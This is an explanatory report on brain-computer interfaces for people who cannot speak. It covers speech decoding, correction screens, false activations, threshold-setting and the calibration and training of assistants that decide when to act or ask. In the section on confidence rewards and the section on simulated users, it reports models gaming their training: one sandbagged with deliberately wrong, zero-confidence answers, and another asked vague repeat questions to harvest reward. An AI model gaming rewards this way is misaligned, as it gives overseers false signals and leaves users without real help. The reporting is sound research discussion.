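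A system that learns from earlier choices could make this worse. If the user often accepts "I am in pain" because it is quick, the model may treat that as a preference and suggest it again, even when the user would rather have been specific. Designers can reduce the risk by letting users edit a phrase after selecting it. They can also offer phrases that cover different likely needs, such as "water", "pain", "cold" and "call someone", rather than four ways of asking for water.

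The published speeds do not show how much steering occurs, because participants had to reproduce a set sentence in one test and could use any phrase with the right meaning in the other. To measure steering, researchers could let people write their own messages, then ask them, without time pressure, whether each message said what they had wanted to say. The Rutgers team plans trials with people who have ALS. If these participants' signals are weaker than those of the healthy volunteers, spelling will take them longer and they will be more tempted to accept an inexact phrase.

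## Everyday use and what users report

Someone who depends on a BCI has to decide hundreds of times a day whether a decoded sentence is good enough to send. Few people have been in that position. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* (2025) reports that over the past two decades, roughly 90 volunteers have received implants to control assistive technology.

Home use began with simpler systems. *A brain-computer interface for long-term independent home use* (Sellers, Vaughan and Wolpaw, 2010) describes a 51-year-old man with ALS who communicated through EEG. His caregivers fitted the electrode cap, and the researchers recalibrated the system over the internet. More recently, a participant with ALS in *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* operated computer applications with six speech commands for three months without recalibration, with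 a median accuracy of 91%.

### Nearly two years with a speech BCI

The longest reported use of a speech BCI is by Casey Harrell, who worked in climate advocacy before he lost his speech and the use of his hands to ALS. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card and colleagues followed him for 22.6 months after surgery. Four small grids of electrodes record from the part of his brain that controls speech, and a decoder turns his attempts to speak into text.

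For the first 280 days, the participant could use the equipment only with a research assistant present. After that, his care partners connected it, which took about 20 minutes. He used it on 364 of the next 397 days, for an average of about 9.5 hours a day. Card and colleagues describe more than 3,800 hours as use without researchers, but their averages suggest that about 300 of those hours came from the first 280 days.

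In that time Harrell communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. He had previously communicated at six to seven words a minute, either through an assistant who could interpret his speech or with a mouse he moved with his head.

### Why 99% of words became 53% of sentences

In periodic tests, Harrell repeated sentences from a screen, and the newest decoder got 99.2% of the words right. At home only Harrell knew what he meant to say, so he rated the sentences himself. He rated 53.3% exactly right as decoded, and made another 12.9% exactly right by correcting them. He rated 26.1% mostly correct and the remaining 7.7%, about 14,000 sentences, incorrect.

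The test result and the home ratings are closer than they look. A sentence is exactly right only if every word is, and Harrell's sentences averaged 10.7 words. If errors were independent, 99.2% word accuracy would make 92% of such sentences exactly right (0.992 to the power of 10.7). But Harrell exceeded 99% only when he tried to voice the words, at about 31 words a minute. He found that tiring and switched to mouthing them silently, which in tests gave 96.5% accuracy at 50 words a minute. By the same calculation, that accuracy would make 68% of sentences exactly right.

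Several things could explain the rest of the gap. Accuracy at home varied with fatigue and topic, and for over a year a software bug interfered with the decoder's background calibration. Getting 53% of sentences right corresponds to getting about 94% of words right, or fewer if the errors cluster in some sentences.

Based on the test results, switching to silent speech raised errors from about 0.3 to 1.7 a minute. Harrell prefers silent speech because it takes less effort and he can correct mistakes on the screen, according to the team's replies to its reviewers (*Peer Review File*, 2026). A user who can check the output may therefore send a less accurate signal, so a decoder that is accurate in tests demanding careful speech may be less accurate in a system with a correction screen.

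Harrell cautioned the researchers about how to read his ratings. He thought most of the completely incorrect sentences came from his "obsession about trying to get the exact right word". The decoder does worse on very short utterances because they give it little context. If he tries one word five times and the decoder gets it right only on the fifth, the log shows four incorrect sentences, although he had only one thing to say.

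The "mostly correct" rating can make the system look better than it was. Harrell used it when at least two-thirds of the words were right. One published example, "very decision because you will see so many jokes", would puzzle any listener. Another, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", might go unnoticed because it is fluent, and this kind of error makes intent drift hard to notice. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) reports that 79% of sentences were correct or mostly correct as decoded and that Harrell corrected another 13%. The study's headline figure of 92% is the sum of these and does not measure how many of his messages a listener would have understood.

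### Releasing a sentence and repairing it

The review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) distinguishes control over whether speech is released from control over how it is worded. Harrell's system gives him both. He ends a sentence by selecting "Done" or pausing for six seconds, and the newer decoder then takes about two more seconds to finalize the text. He can correct the sentence, have it spoken aloud, type it into his computer, or mark it as incorrect and move on. He selects buttons by looking at them for half a second to a second.

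In an interview published with *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Harrell said that he checks whether he can fix a sentence with one wrong word, but marks it incorrect without trying if it is "completely hot garbage". He began checking every one-word mistake after the researchers told him this was important because the sentences he confirms as correct become training data for the decoder. Some of his diligence therefore comes from being a research participant, and an ordinary customer might correct less.

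One user turns the rating step off three or four times a week, either because his chair is too far from the eye tracker or because he needs to talk quickly in an emergency. He estimates that this affects less than 1% of his sentences, but they may include some of the most important ones. A system that always required confirmation would delay him when he was in a hurry and stop working whenever the eye tracker couldn't track his eyes.

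Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface*, describe how they and Harrell developed the correction screen. At first he had to say the whole sentence again, which proved impractical. They then built three versions in turn:

| Correction screen | Average time spent | Sentences fully correct afterwards | Time per fully correct sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
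| Choose among whole sentences | 19 s | 40% | 48 s |
| Also replace single words, on a separate screen | 34 s | 41% | 83 s |
| Both on one screen, with more ways to edit | 62 s | 59% | 105 s |

The percentages cover only the sentences he tried to correct, and the last column is the average time divided by the success rate. By that measure, each fully correct sentence took more than twice as long with the third version as with the first. Still, the third version gave him a way to finish correcting a sentence, which the others often did not.

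Harrell could have rated a sentence "mostly correct" and moved on at any point. An average sentence takes him about 11 seconds to say, but he was willing to take more than five times as long to repair one. He was selective about which sentences he repaired. About 85,000 came out less than perfect, and he made 23,566 of them fully correct. His attempts succeeded between 40% and 59% of the time, so he must have tried to correct roughly 40,000 to 59,000 sentences, or about half to two-thirds of the imperfect ones. Peracha and colleagues point out that a nearly correct sentence is often enough in conversation, while a report or a written message may need every word right.

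The rise from 41% to 59% is weaker evidence about the redesigned screen. The team installed a more accurate decoder two weeks before the new screen, so the sentences may have had fewer errors to fix. Nobody tested the old and new screens with the same decoder. Harrell's sentences also became longer in later months, which could explain some of the extra time.

Harrell's most reliable way to edit a sentence was to type a replacement word on the on-screen keyboard. This produced a fully correct sentence 76% of the time, compared with 65% for the other editing options. A keyboard also lets a user enter an unusual name, such as Tam, even if the language model does not suggest it.

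### Sentences from a sleeping user

Harrell's decoder sometimes produced nonsense sentences while he was asleep. To study this, the team counted him as tired or asleep if the eye tracker had not detected his gaze for at least two minutes. *Peer Review File* reports that 3,714 of about 143,000 sentences (2.6%) met this criterion, with at least five on 37% of days. Some were probably real attempts to speak, so the number of false activations is unknown.

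These sentences did little harm because the system speaks a sentence aloud only if Harrell selects that option. An assistant that carried out each decoded request immediately would have acted on some of these sentences in the middle of the night. Later updates let him turn off speech detection. They also paused the computer's cursor whenever he looked at the BCI's own screen, which prevented stray clicks on his computer.

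The log has no comparable figure for missed commands. When the decoder fails to detect an attempt to speak, there is no sentence to rate, and the researchers could not ask Harrell about every silence. The ratings therefore cover only the sentences the decoder produced and may leave out some of his most frustrating moments.

Harrell could set the threshold for mouse clicks himself. The decoder looked for an attempted click in a 70-millisecond window divided into 10-millisecond steps. By default, at least 80% of the steps had to look like a click. Harrell often lowered this to 60% when he began using the cursor, and his average over 126 days was 64%. He apparently preferred some extra false clicks to having to try again. But he also set the cursor a little slower than its default speed.

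### Voice assistants that wake by mistake

Voice assistants provide evidence about false activations from far more homes. A smart speaker is meant to respond only after a wake word such as "Alexa", so the wake word is a gate, like the imagined password for inner speech. In 2020, Dubois and colleagues played 134 hours of television dialogue to popular smart speakers twice. Some devices activated by mistake up to 0.95 times an hour, and on some, a tenth of these activations lasted at least ten seconds. The same year, Schönherr and colleagues found more than 1,000 sound sequences that accidentally triggered assistants, including "election", which could be mistaken for "Alexa".

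These measurements are old, and manufacturers have since updated the devices. The tests also used continuous television dialogue, whereas people at home are often silent. Still, a rate of false activations that seems low for one smart speaker adds up across millions. The main harm is to privacy, unlike that of a misfiring robot arm. A speaker that activates by mistake typically sends audio to the company's servers, so it can record a private conversation even if the assistant does nothing else.

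Users alleged in two American lawsuits that Siri and Google Assistant had recorded them without a wake word and that the recordings had reached other parties or influenced advertising. Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a settlement made public in January 2025, and Google agreed to pay $68 million a year later. Both companies denied wrongdoing. The settlements don't establish whether the allegations were true or how often the assistants activated by mistake.

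Harrell's BCI raises the same privacy issue on a smaller scale. It saves data unless he turns on a privacy mode, so the researchers could count the sentences it produced while he seemed to be asleep. Someone who falls asleep unexpectedly can't turn that mode on first.

### How much help people want

Surveys of prospective users suggest that many would accept an imperfect decoder but few would accept frequent false activations. In 2011, Huggins and colleagues interviewed 61 people with ALS by telephone. An accuracy of at least 90% would satisfy 84% of them, and the same share would be satisfied with a BCI that accidentally left standby no more than once every two to four hours. The gate that Sultan and colleagues tested made about 11 false starts per hour of rest, more than 20 times that rate, although leaving standby and starting a robot arm are different events.

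Harrell's own answers are very positive. Peracha and colleagues surveyed him three times at six-month intervals, and he rated his independence while using the system at four or five out of five. He gave independence during setup the lowest score because someone else has to connect the equipment. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, written with Card, he credits the system with letting him read to his daughter and join in family conversations. He also calls the researchers his friends and helped design the system he was rating, so his answers can't show how a less involved user would feel.

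One of the three improvements Harrell most wants is a decoder that produces his voice in real time, without text in between. He spends a minute repairing a sentence, but this decoder would leave him little or no time to check one before others heard it. The two preferences are compatible because a minute's delay can spoil a joke but not an email. People who speak aloud also make mistakes and correct themselves afterwards. For conversation, Harrell seems to want that ability more than a chance to approve each sentence.

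Other users let an AI do more of the wording. Scientific American describes a volunteer with a Neuralink implant who cannot speak. The AI chatbot Grok suggests and drafts his replies, which helps him converse at a typical speed. If he wrote every word himself, he would fall behind the conversation, and others might speak for him or stop waiting. Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, worries that a chatbot involved in all of a person's communication would have an outsized influence on what they say and, over time, on who they are.

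The two concerns about losing one's voice call for different evidence. Reply speed and conversation length would show whether the volunteer is taking part more. To learn whether the chatbot is changing his opinions, researchers would need to compare its drafts with what he writes when he has plenty of time.

Users can also get the result they intended without feeling that the action was their own. Nancy Smith, who was paralysed in a car crash, played simple tunes by imagining a keyboard while a BCI decoded her brain activity. She said that it felt as if "the keys just automatically hit themselves". The system had learned to detect her intention hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to play. It played the notes she wanted, so by the usual measures it was working well, but she did not feel that she was playing them.

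An experiment described in PsyPost's *Brain-controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload with users* compared three levels of help from a robot. Participants felt less in control with full automation, and many found the lowest level of help tiring because they had to manage navigation, object selection and commands themselves. An intermediate version succeeded in 80% of tasks, compared with 66.7% for full automation, and preserved more of the sense of control. It also used accurate eye tracking to compensate for noisy EEG, which may explain some of its advantage. Because full automation failed more often, the result does not show how much control people would give up for a robot that worked better than they could.

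People's requests also depend on what they have tried. Someone who has used only a slow speller may welcome any suggestion, but a user whose robot has just knocked over a glass may want to approve every movement. Harrell says his daily routine with the BCI is a little boring, which he takes as a good sign. Someone with a less accurate decoder might feel very differently about the same correction screen.

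### Responsibility for what comes out

A wrong sentence in Harrell's own synthetic voice will sound like something he chose to say. To work out who is responsible, it helps to separate wording the speech from releasing it. If he reads a sentence and plays it aloud, he has released it, even if a language model supplied a word. If the system speaks without waiting for him, he has controlled neither the wording nor the release, and the designer who removed the check is more responsible.

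Real cases will often fall between full agreement and rejection. Harrell may play a sentence with one wrong word because correcting it would interrupt a conversation. Playing it shows that he accepted the sentence under time pressure, not that he agreed with every word. A listener who knows this can ask what he meant. For a legal document or a medical decision, asking him to confirm the wording separately, with more time, would be fairer than treating the first version as final.

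Matt Angle, chief executive of the brain-computer interface company Paradromics, describes AI as a dial that lets users trade agency for speed. He asks whether people who hand over some control will find the resulting actions alien or come to feel that they wanted them all along. If they come to feel that way, asking them afterwards will not reliably reveal the machine's mistakes. Defining intent as what a user would confirm works best when the user answers before seeing what the machine has done.

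### Who should choose the thresholds

The theory of when to act, ask or wait requires someone to assign a value to each outcome. The strongest argument for letting users do this is that they live with the consequences. Harrell loses a few seconds to either a false click or a missed one, but only he knows which annoys him more. The designers' default was stricter than the setting he usually preferred.

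Designers know more than users about how a setting will behave. A sensitivity of 0.4, the setting Harrell often chose, means little to someone who doesn't know how many false clicks it will produce. A user may also learn about a rare but serious error only when it happens. A menu could partly fix this by offering "about two unwanted clicks an hour, and one missed click in 20" instead of a number between zero and one, provided the designer has measured those rates for that user.

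Defaults matter even when users can change them. The click setting reset to its default whenever Harrell's system started, so he had to readjust it each time. Someone with a worse signal or less energy might leave it at the value the designer chose.

After the UCLA copilot study, the neurologist Mark Cook warned that shared autonomy should not reduce the user's own autonomy, since an AI might override or misread what the user wants. Synchron, a brain-computer interface company, has found an error signal that appears just before a user selects the wrong option on a screen. Correcting the mistake automatically would save time, but the machine would be acting for the user before they knew that anything was wrong. Synchron's chief executive, Tom Oxley, asks whether a system might ever act on a user's behalf without their consent.

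A user could agree to such corrections in advance, much as people turn on automatic spelling correction. This consent to a general policy would be meaningful only if the user knows how often the policy fails, can see each correction and can turn the feature off. It is a weaker basis for actions that cannot be undone, because the user would discover a mistake too late to object.

Farahany and her colleagues propose a legal duty for BCI developers to act in their users' best interests, as doctors and lawyers must. The duty would help if a company set a low threshold to improve its usage figures. It would not settle every dispute, since a person's best interests can conflict with what they want. For example, a user might ask for a robot arm that brings hot tea without checking first. The developer might refuse, to protect the user from burns, and the user might reply that people without a disability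 take that risk every morning.

UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural organisation, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. The recommendation describes itself as the first global standard-setting instrument in the field, adopted by 194 member states. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, it is not legally binding and also addresses research organisations and private companies. It calls for people to keep control over their minds and bodies, and for developers, researchers and users to be accountable for their actions, according to UN News (2025). An official quoted there says "Humans have to be in the loop" and calls for transparency and redress.

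Both sides can appeal to these principles. Requiring approval for each action keeps a human in the loop, but if every approval takes several seconds, the user may be unable to finish a meal without help. Control over one's body could equally mean the right to choose a machine that requires fewer approvals. The principles are more useful for deciding what a user is owed at any threshold, such as a record of what the machine did, an explanation, and a way to complain.

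It is reasonable to let users set the thresholds for actions that are easy to reverse and affect mainly themselves, such as clicks and drafts. For actions that could injure someone, designers and regulators should set a minimum threshold that users can raise but cannot lower on their own. The hardest cases are actions like fetching hot tea, where the risk falls mostly on a user who understands it. In these cases, a supervised trial would give both sides better evidence than a general rule.

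People with the noisiest signals have the most at stake in these settings and are the least able to change them. If a carer chooses the settings instead, the carer's interests may differ from the user's. A false call for help at night wakes the carer, while a missed one leaves the user waiting, so a tired carer has a reason to prefer a higher threshold. A user with a progressive illness could record their preferences while they can still communicate clearly, and the carer could review them with the user whenever the signal is good enough.

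## Training an assistant to judge when to act

A threshold protects the user only if the assistant's probabilities are about right, and the assistant can improve them only by learning from cases where someone knows what the user wanted. Such cases are scarce. When a person looks at a cup and the arm fetches it, the log contains the gaze signal and the arm's movement, but not whether the person wanted the cup. Machine learning researchers call this missing information a label, and designers have four main substitutes for it.

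### Substitutes for the missing label

In a cued task, the system gives the user a goal, such as looking at the third button. This makes the label nearly certain, but the user cannot do anything else with the device in the meantime, as Wilson and colleagues point out, and has to repeat the task whenever the signal drifts. People may also produce a different signal when they follow a cue. In *ASHA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) calibrated a gaze interface by recording people's eyes while they watched videos of a robot arm. They suspect that this worked poorly for many participants because watching an arm differs from steering one. A cued session also gives the assistant no examples of moments when the user wants nothing, unless the designer cues rest too.

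Later corrections are easier to collect because they come from ordinary use. A word the user deletes was probably wrong, but they may leave a word either because it was right or because they were too tired to fix it.

A third substitute is the place where a movement ended. If the cursor stops on a button and the user clicks, the system can assume the user was heading there all along and label the preceding seconds with that button as the target.

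Error signals in the brain need no effort from the user, but they are noisy labels. The classifier from the racing game caught 75% of wrong lane changes and flagged 5% of correct ones. If 20 of 100 actions were wrong, it would flag 15 of them and four of the correct ones. The recorded success rate would be 81%, close to the true 80%, but nine of the 100 labels would be wrong. Such labels are good enough for monitoring a decoder's overall accuracy but less useful for teaching it which actions were mistakes.

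### Inferring where a cursor was going

Wilson and colleagues tested the third substitute most thoroughly, in a study that was part of BrainGate2, a clinical trial of implanted electrodes. Their program divides the screen into a grid of possible targets. A statistical model uses the cursor's past path to estimate the most likely sequence of targets, with a confidence level for each moment. The program then retrains the decoder as if the user had been pushing towards those targets, giving more weight to the moments with higher confidence. An older method infers targets only from the items the user selected, so it gets no training data while they hover or browse.

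The main alternative, which doesn't use targets, is to find a way to map today's brain activity onto the pattern from an earlier day so that the old decoder still works.

The researchers first compared the methods on pairs of sessions drawn from five years of recordings. On pairs where the signal had changed moderately, both approaches typically came within about 10% of a decoder retrained with the true targets. When it had changed a lot, both failed. This suggested making many small updates rather than one large one, but the recorded sessions were too far apart to test that, so the team simulated 60 days of drift with daily updates:

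| Daily update | Average time to reach a target on day 60 |
|---|---|
| None, apart from cursor speed | 9.6 s |
| Matching of brain activity | about twice as long as with true targets |
| Targets inferred from selections | 1.8 s |
| Targets inferred from the cursor's path | 1.5 s |
| True targets | 1.5 s |

The matching method failed because each day's map was slightly wrong and the next day's map was built on it. When the researchers started it from a badly misaligned decoder, even large amounts of new data did not remove the old error. Inferring the user's targets removed it, because users who see the cursor veer off steer it back and usually reach the target eventually. Their path therefore shows where they were going even when the decoder is poor. Inferring targets failed on widely separated recordings because the users could not react to the new cursor.

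The team then tried the method live for a month with a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury. After the first day, the program retrained without the true targets. He reached targets faster with this method than with either the matching method or a fixed decoder, and the matching method was often no better than the fixed decoder. On day 28 the fixed decoder partly recovered, presumably because his brain activity had moved back towards its original pattern, so the last session was an easier test. The trial supports using inferred targets, but in only one person, and the evidence that the matching method's errors accumulate comes from the simulation.

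The researchers used recordings of a second participant writing emails, browsing and reading. Labels from the cursor's path were better than labels from selections when there were less than about 20 minutes of data, but he did not try the retrained decoder.

These labels record where the user was going but not whether they wanted to go anywhere. If the cursor drifts into a corner while the user rests, the corner will look like the user's target. With shared autonomy, the assistant's own guess also partly determines where the path ends, so retraining on that endpoint could create the same self-confirming loop as inferring a goal from the arm's motion.

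### Correcting confidence after training

A designer with some labelled examples can repair a decoder's confidence without retraining it. The usual method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended in the 2017 paper that documented overconfidence in neural networks. A network gives each option a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number, T, before the conversion:

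P(option) = exp(score ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(score ÷ T)

The designer picks the T that makes the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples the network was not trained on. A T above one makes the network less confident. With two options, a T of 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1). If an assistant should act when the adjusted probability is above 87.5% (7 to 1), the raw confidence would need to be above 98% (49 to 1).

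Temperature scaling keeps the options in the same order, so the decoder makes as many mistakes as before. It could lower the average confidence of the decoder that was 30% accurate from 73% to about 30%. That would match the decoder's accuracy, but with four commands it is barely better than a guess, so the assistant would rarely have grounds to act. The designer also needs new labels to refit the temperature when the signal drifts.

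### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can also reward good confidence from the start, with a scoring rule that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. A proper scoring rule gives the best average score to someone who states the probability they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If the true chance of being right is p, the average score is

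p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. For a guess with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, stating 90% gives 0.25 and stating 100% gives 0.30. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, stating 70% would give an average penalty of 0.42 and stating 100% only 0.30, so exaggerating would lower the penalty.

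When the labels are known, as after a cued session, a designer can train the decoder on the score directly, which *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) recommends over trial and error. Language models that reason before they answer usually learn from rewards instead, and the standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It gives a lucky guess as much credit as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier score from it:

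reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − Brier score

If the model honestly reports the probability p that its answer is right, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². It therefore gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and honestly reporting that probability.

Both halves of the reward are necessary. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the Brier score alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. The model had learned to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence, which get a perfect score. When they kept the reward for correctness but doubled the weight of the Brier score, the average reward for an honest attempt became 2p² − p, where p is the chance of being right. This is negative when p is below 50%, so a deliberately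 wrong answer with zero confidence gets a higher reward. On one set of questions, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy ones and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones, as one would expect of a model that gives up when it is unsure. An assistant trained this way could deliberately fetch the wrong object and correctly report that it was wrong.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, also have the model state its confidence in its reasoning. They penalise that confidence if the answer is wrong, and any gap between it and the confidence in the answer if the answer is right. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) from both teams, for models with seven or eight billion parameters:

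| Training | Familiar kind of question | Unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues: before training | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| With Brier score | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Lee and Lee: before training | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| With Brier score | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| With Brier score and reasoning confidence | 0.15 | 0.17 |

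In both studies, training with the ordinary reward worsened calibration on unfamiliar questions, while adding the Brier score made it much better. The remaining error can still lead to wrong decisions. If a gap of 0.17 is all overconfidence, a stated 90% means 73%, and an assistant with a threshold of 87.5% would act when it should ask. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate model to judge the first one's answers. Its gap was 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on unfamiliar ones, so a designer who cannot retrain the main model can get most of the benefit from a separate one.

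Tan and colleagues describe rewards that bias a model towards under- or overconfidence. For a designer worried about false activations, it seems better to keep the model's probabilities accurate and raise the threshold for acting than to choose a reward that favours underconfidence. The threshold can then vary with the harm a mistake would do, so that it differs between bringing an unwanted empty cup and bringing unwanted hot tea, whereas an underconfident model understates its confidence in both cases.

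### Learning the choice itself

Instead of estimating a probability and comparing it with a threshold, an assistant can learn directly from the consequences of acting, asking and waiting. The designer writes a reward that charges for each kind of cost:

reward = value of the outcome − cost of questions − cost of delay

The assistant tries each choice in many situations and gradually favours those that score higher. If the penalties match the actual harm or inconvenience to the user, it should end up behaving as if it had the right thresholds. Tan and colleagues discuss a simple version for a model that can answer or abstain. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t), where t is the confidence threshold. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above t. If t is 87.5%, a wrong answer loses 7 points.

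Real users can't supply enough trials for an assistant to learn when to act. In the first cup example, with a 70% chance that the user wants the cup, asking is worth 0.84 on average and acting 0.70. The outcome of acting varies so much that the assistant would need to try each option about 45 times to distinguish this difference from chance. In 13 or 14 of its tries at acting, it would fetch a cup the user didn't want. It would then have learned what to do only for that object at that probability.

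A policy learned this way also has the designer's penalties built in. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains an assistant under many different penalties and gives it the current values as numbers, so that a user can change them later. Someone who is tired in the evening could raise the penalty for asking a question without retraining the assistant.

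### Learning from a backspace and a button

Two systems from the early 2020s learned from real people with noisy signals, and both kept the number of trials low by starting from something that already worked. Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *X2T*, had 12 people choose among eight words on a screen by looking at them, with an ordinary webcam as the eye tracker. The system treated a word as wrong if the user pressed backspace and as right otherwise. From this it learned to predict whether the user would delete a given choice, and combined the prediction with the original gaze decoder:

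P(choose word) ∝ P(no backspace | gaze, word) × P(word | original decoder)

The original decoder grew less accurate during a session, probably because people moved their heads or the light changed. X2T kept its accuracy, and 10 of the 12 participants did better with it. In a pilot with one person who had electrodes on the surface of the brain, X2T chose the right action in 61% of 300 steps, compared with 46% for an older decoder replayed on the same signals.

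Labels from one user may be of little use for another. In a test of the method on recorded handwriting, a system trained on one person's writing recognised at most 6% of the characters written by any of three other people.

Chen and colleagues gave 12 people a harder task, moving a simulated robot arm by gaze to flip switches or reach bottles. Users pressed a button to say whether each attempt had succeeded. Each attempt yielded only one answer, so the arm first practised useful movements on its own, and the users' answers only had to teach it which movement to make in response to a gaze. The system also learned from failures. If someone failed three times and then flipped the left switch, it relabelled the first three attempts on the assumption that the person had wanted that switch all along. Most participants improved within about ten minutes. In tests with simulated users, the system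 succeeded at the switch task 83% of the time with relabelling and 54% without it.

Relabelling assumes that people keep trying to get the same thing. If a user looks at the cup three times, gets the glass each time and finally accepts it, the system will learn that looking at the cup means "glass".

Both systems also relied on a second, clear input channel. Participants in the X2T study deleted wrong words and kept correct ones in 98.6% of cases, but Gao and colleagues assume that the user can signal a backspace independently of the gaze decoder. A user who has only the noisy channel will correct the system less often, and the system will misread some of those corrections.

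### Practising on simulated conversations

Current work on language models uses simulated users to get thousands of trials. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) started with detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as a short request. The assistant could question a simulated user who had the full description but was told to answer only what was asked. The assistant's reward was the share of missing details it recovered.

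With one question per missing detail, training raised that share from 28% to 78%. Without questions, the trained and untrained assistants both recovered about 14%, so the training had taught the assistant to ask better questions rather than to guess better. But the assistant had not learned when to stop asking, and when it could decide how many questions to ask, it usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

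The team then tested the assistant with 76 people in 456 sessions, where the task was to describe a picture well enough for an image generator to reproduce it. With the trained assistant, people got closer to the picture with fewer questions and in less time. The assistant asked a question at every turn and people decided when to stop, so the results are good evidence about the quality of its questions but don't show whether it can judge when to ask one.

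In the simulations, answers to the trained assistant's questions were also 7 to 10 words longer. The extra words hardly matter to someone who can type, but they add roughly two or three minutes to each answer at about 20 characters a minute, the speed healthy people managed with a recent brain-controlled speller. A designer who trains an assistant for someone using such a speller should penalize the length of the user's replies as well as each question the assistant asks.

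Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward the two skills separately. To grade a question, they measure how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model gives to the correct answer. To teach the assistant when to ask, they add 0.3 for a question about an ambiguous query, and subtract 0.3 for a needless question or for a missing one. Leaving a clear query alone earns nothing. If a is the chance that a query is ambiguous, asking pays under this bonus when

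0.3a − 0.3(1 − a) > −0.3a

which means a must be above one third. If a needless question cost 0.9 instead, a would have to be above 60%.

After training, the assistant asked about 87% of ambiguous queries and 26% of clear ones. Earlier training on example conversations alone had produced a model that never asked. But only about 16% of the queries in this dataset were ambiguous, so in 100 queries the assistant would ask about 14 useful questions and 22 needless ones. A person who needs six seconds to make each selection would probably prefer the higher penalty for asking.

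All these assistants read clear text, and their simulated users gave clear answers, so applying the results to a noisy channel is an extrapolation. The assistants should still be able to pick informative questions, since that depends on what the user might want. Their learned habit of when to ask may not carry over, because it reflects how burdensome and how reliable answers were in training. There is some encouraging evidence from shared autonomy. Farhadi and colleagues trained their assistant on simulated steering, from easy tasks to hard ones, and it then helped 12 people with game controllers. For conversation, the equivalent would be training with a simulated user who communicates through a noisy decoder.

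### When silence counts as consent

X2T assumes that an action was right if the user didn't correct it, which can mislead an assistant when corrections take effort. Suppose an assistant takes 100 actions and 20 are wrong. The user corrects 10 of these and leaves the other 10 because fixing them isn't worth the time. The log then records 10 failures and 90 successes. An assistant that learns from this log will report 90% confidence for actions that are right 80% of the time, and it will look perfectly calibrated when checked against that log.

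With the threshold of 0.875 from the first cup example, the assistant now acts when it should ask. When the true probability of being right is 80%, acting is worth 0.80 and asking is worth 0.86. Because the assistant doesn't ask, it also misses the answers that could have shown the mistake.

A user who is too tired to correct every error inflates the recorded success rate. If they correct only five of the 20 errors, the rate rises to 95% although nothing has improved. This passes even the 0.94 threshold for hot tea, and the arm would bring unwanted tea one time in five.

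The designer can correct the total if they know how often users object. Let t be the share of wrong actions that draw a correction and f the share of right actions that do. Then

true error rate = (share of actions corrected − f) ÷ (t − f)

Here t is 0.5 and f is zero, so the true error rate is 0.10 ÷ 0.5, or 20%. The same formula works for error signals. With 19% of actions flagged, it gives (0.19 − 0.05) ÷ 0.70, also 20%.

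To estimate t, the assistant has to ask the user about some of the actions they left alone. It should pick these at random, because the doubtful ones contain more errors than the rest and would skew the estimate. Of the 90 uncorrected actions, ten are wrong, so 30 questions would find about three errors. At six seconds each, the questions would take three minutes, which the assistant could spread over several days. Until it has an estimate, it should treat silence as a missing label. Afterwards, it can count each uncorrected action as 89% likely to be right (80 out of 90) instead of certainly right.

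This corrects the average but not every case. Users may correct a wrong name and ignore a wrong comma, or give up on commands that the decoder never gets right. If so, t differs between kinds of action, and the designer must estimate it separately, at least for the actions that could do harm.

### Simulated users who help too much

An assistant that practises on simulated users will also learn their quirks. In early experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, the simulated user revealed the next part of its goal in response to any vague question, so the assistant learned to ask repeatedly whether the user wanted to add anything else. This earned high rewards in training but was useless for finding out a particular detail. It would also be about the most laborious question for a person who spells with a BCI to answer.

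The simplest remedy is a simulated user who reveals only what a question specifically asks for, as in the image study. Another is to make the users more varied. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes simulated users who are vague, emotional or have lasting personalities. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trains agents on users who are less than ideal, because earlier tests had found that agents given faulty input tend to act rather than ask. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a simulator when a judge cannot tell its messages from those of the real person it imitates. That work used chats and forum posts, but a simulator of people with ALS who write by brain signal would need recordings of such people, and few exist.

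Training an assistant on realistic user behaviour may still not teach it the intended lesson. M R and colleagues trained one version of their assistant on impatient users, who could stop answering at any point, and expected it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. With impatient users, this version did slightly worse than the version trained on patient users.

### Users who adapt to the assistant

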